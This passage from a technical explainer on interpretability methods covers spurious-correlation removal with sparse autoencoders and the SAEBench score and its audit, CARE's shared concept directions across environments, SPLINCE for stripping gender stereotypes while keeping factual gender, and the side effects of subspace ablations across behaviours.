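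SHIFT is meant to work even if nobody knows the unintended signal in advance. This experiment doesn't fully test that, because the researchers who judged the features had created the link with gender themselves. A stronger test would use judges who didn't know which signal to look for.

### The spurious correlation removal score

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of how well an SAE separates concepts. The test uses four pairs of professions from the biographies, with gender as the spurious factor, and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, with sentiment as the spurious factor. For each pair, the score is computed in four steps:

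1. Train a linear classifier on data in which the intended and spurious labels always agree. Measure its accuracy on balanced data, A_base.
2. Train another classifier to predict the spurious label, and find the n SAE features that contribute most to its predictions.
3. Set those features to zero and measure the first classifier's accuracy on balanced data again, A_abl.
4. Measure the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept, A_oracle.

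The score is:

(A_abl - A_base) / (A_oracle - A_base)

A score of 0 means that removing the features did not improve accuracy, and 1 means that it raised accuracy to that of the third classifier. With the profession accuracies in the table above, SHIFT without further training would score (88.5 - 61.9) / (93.0 - 61.9) = 0.86. Unlike SHIFT, the automatic version needs labels for the spurious factor, so it doesn't test whether a person could find an unknown shortcut.

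Karvonen and colleagues vary n, the number of deleted features, from 5 to 500 and focus on 20, which is few enough for a person to reasonably inspect. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, scored highest on Gemma-2-2B but not on the much smaller Pythia-160M. For most other SAE types, the score fell as the SAE grew, possibly because a larger SAE splits one concept across more features, so deleting a fixed number of them removes less of the concept.

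*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits the benchmark, which Chanin helped create, and gives good reason to distrust these rankings. One widely used SAE averaged 0.174 with 10 features removed and 0.351 with 500. Scores varied when the test was rerun with different random seeds, so a difference between two SAEs tested once each would need to be at least 0.031 with 10 features removed, or 0.086 with 500, to be reliable. With 10 features removed, the score also fell during training for two of four SAEs.

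Chanin then trained 35 SAEs on synthetic representations with known true features. The table shows the rank correlation between the removal score and how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones.

| Features removed | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 100 | -0.15 |
| 500 | -0.64 |

Even with 10 features removed, a perfect SAE built from the true directions scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Each spurious factor in this test was a single true feature, so a perfect SAE needs to delete only one, and the other nine deletions may do damage. An SAE that spreads the factor over several features could benefit from deleting more. Chanin recommends against using the score at all. The audit's synthetic data may differ from real language models, but a score that can rank a perfect SAE below trained ones is poor evidence that an SAE has isolated a spurious concept.

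### A shared direction and a remainder for each environment

The methods above assume that a concept has the same directions in every context. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, allow the directions to vary between environments, such as different styles of prompt. Their method, CARE, learns a unit vector w_0 that all environments share and a vector w_z for each environment z. It then makes w_z perpendicular to w_0:

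r_z = (I - w_0 w_0^T) w_z

CARE scales r_z to unit length, then predicts whether the concept is present from the score w_0 · h + r_z · h + b, where h is the representation and b is a constant. One term in the training loss measures the error of this score, and another measures the error of r_z · h alone, which keeps the remainder informative. An optional third term penalises differences between environments in how well the shared direction predicts the concept.

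CARE resembles the common-specific decomposition of Piratla and colleagues, but it keeps the specific parts for use when the environment is known. The projection separates the common and specific parts without deleting anything from the language model.

Karlekar and colleagues tested whether CARE could recognise singular and plural subjects, harmful requests, and toxic statements. In the training data, 95% of singular subjects appeared in simple sentences, and 95% of plural subjects appeared in sentences with a relative clause. The researchers then reversed these proportions. For harmful requests, the environments were direct and disguised prompts. The next table compares CARE with ordinary logistic regression.

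| Task and model | Logistic regression, same link | Logistic regression, reversed link | CARE, shared direction, reversed link | CARE, both parts, reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject number, GPT-2 (layer 10) | 93.2% | 19.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| Subject number, Gemma-2B | 92.5% | 9.2% | 68.5% | 12.8% |
| Subject number, Ministral-3B | 92.9% | 7.2% | 79.4% | 6.1% |
| Harmful requests, Gemma-2B | 94.5% | 46.5% | 81.5% | 43.4% |
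| Harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B (layer 10) | 94.6% | 33.6% | 44.5% | 42.0% |

The shared direction generalised much better than logistic regression in most rows, although its accuracy was below 50% on Qwen. Adding the remainder often reintroduced the shortcut. A classifier that used only sentence structure would be about 95% accurate with the original link between structure and label and 5% accurate with the link reversed. CARE's combined score on Ministral was close to both figures (93.3% and 6.1%). In training, nearly all the examples in each environment had the same label, so the remainder could predict most labels by identifying the environment.

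The shared direction also did well in environments not seen in training. On toxic statements about five demographic groups absent from the training data, it was the most accurate method in 11 of 15 comparisons. On 400 prompts from WildGuard, a separate safety dataset, Gemma-2B's shared direction recognised harmful requests with 79.7% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for the best competing method and 64.7% for CARE's combined score.

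A direction that measures a concept poorly can still be effective for changing the model's output. For subject number in GPT-2, the difference between the average representations of singular and plural examples was only 6.0% accurate when the link was reversed. Yet intervening along that direction made the opposite verb form about three times as likely as the original. Intervening along CARE's combined direction did not make the opposite form more likely than the original.

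Karlekar and colleagues tested whether the remainders contain part of the concept by exchanging them between environments. In partly synthetic data, the exchange made almost no difference when the concept depended only on a shared direction, but greatly reduced accuracy when each environment had its own direction. This check is useful before deleting environment-specific directions, because some of them may carry the concept.

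### Removing stereotypes while keeping facts

Words can carry factual or stereotypical information about gender. "Waitress" refers to a woman by definition, while "nurse" only suggests one by stereotype. In the SPLINCE paper, Holstege and colleagues tried to remove the stereotypical information from the last layer of three Llama models while preserving the factual information. They gave the models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured the odds that the next word was "he" instead of "she". They then used a regression to estimate how these odds depended on each profession's stereotype and factual scores.

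The table shows how much a one-point increase in each score multiplies the odds of "he". A value of 1 means no effect.

| Edit | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, factual | Llama 3 8B, stereotype | Llama 3 8B, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL (orthogonal) | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

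All three edits removed most of the stereotype effect and slightly reversed what remained. The orthogonal projection damaged factual information the most. The choice of projection matters here because the model's output layer is frozen.

Holstege and colleagues say that SPLINCE preserved or increased the use of factual information, which is true of the two Llama 2 models but not of Llama 3 8B, where the factual effect fell from 19.02 to 13.43. The increase on Llama 2 7B, from 15.71 to 24.27, isn't clearly an improvement, because the magnification described earlier may have given the model a stronger preference than it originally had.

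SPLINCE was also tested on Winobias, a set of sentences in which the model must work out which of two professions a pronoun refers to. It improved accuracy more than the other edits did on two of the three models, especially when the correct answer went against the stereotype.

### Side effects on other behaviours

SPLINCE protects only the information that the user names, so an edit can still change other behaviours. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) studied these side effects in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They estimated a two-dimensional subspace for each of several behaviours and found that removing a behaviour's subspace often affected other behaviours about as much as the intended one.

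The researchers also measured how much the subspaces overlap. If the columns of B_1 and B_2 are orthonormal bases for two subspaces of rank k, the overlap (with ‖·‖² again the sum of squared entries) is:

‖B_1^T B_2‖² / k

Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5. Pairs with more overlap tended to affect each other more, but some pairs with high overlap barely interacted, and some with low overlap interacted strongly.

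Overlap also can't explain why removing behaviour A's subspace may change B a lot while removing B's hardly changes A, because overlap is symmetric. The earlier formula for the effect of deleting a direction shows how this asymmetry can arise. If the score for behaviour B is w_B · h, removing a unit direction a changes it by -(a · h)(a · w_B), which depends on how strongly a is active and how much B's score relies on it. The effect of removing B's direction depends instead on how strongly that direction is active and how much A's score relies on it. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which subspaces closer to the directions most associated with the model's final decision tended to have larger effects on other behaviours.

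The experiments measured changes in the relative probability of two fixed responses, so the effects on freely written answers could be larger or smaller. Removing more directions per behaviour increased the side effects, which is a reason to keep the rank low even when removing more would eliminate the unwanted concept more completely.
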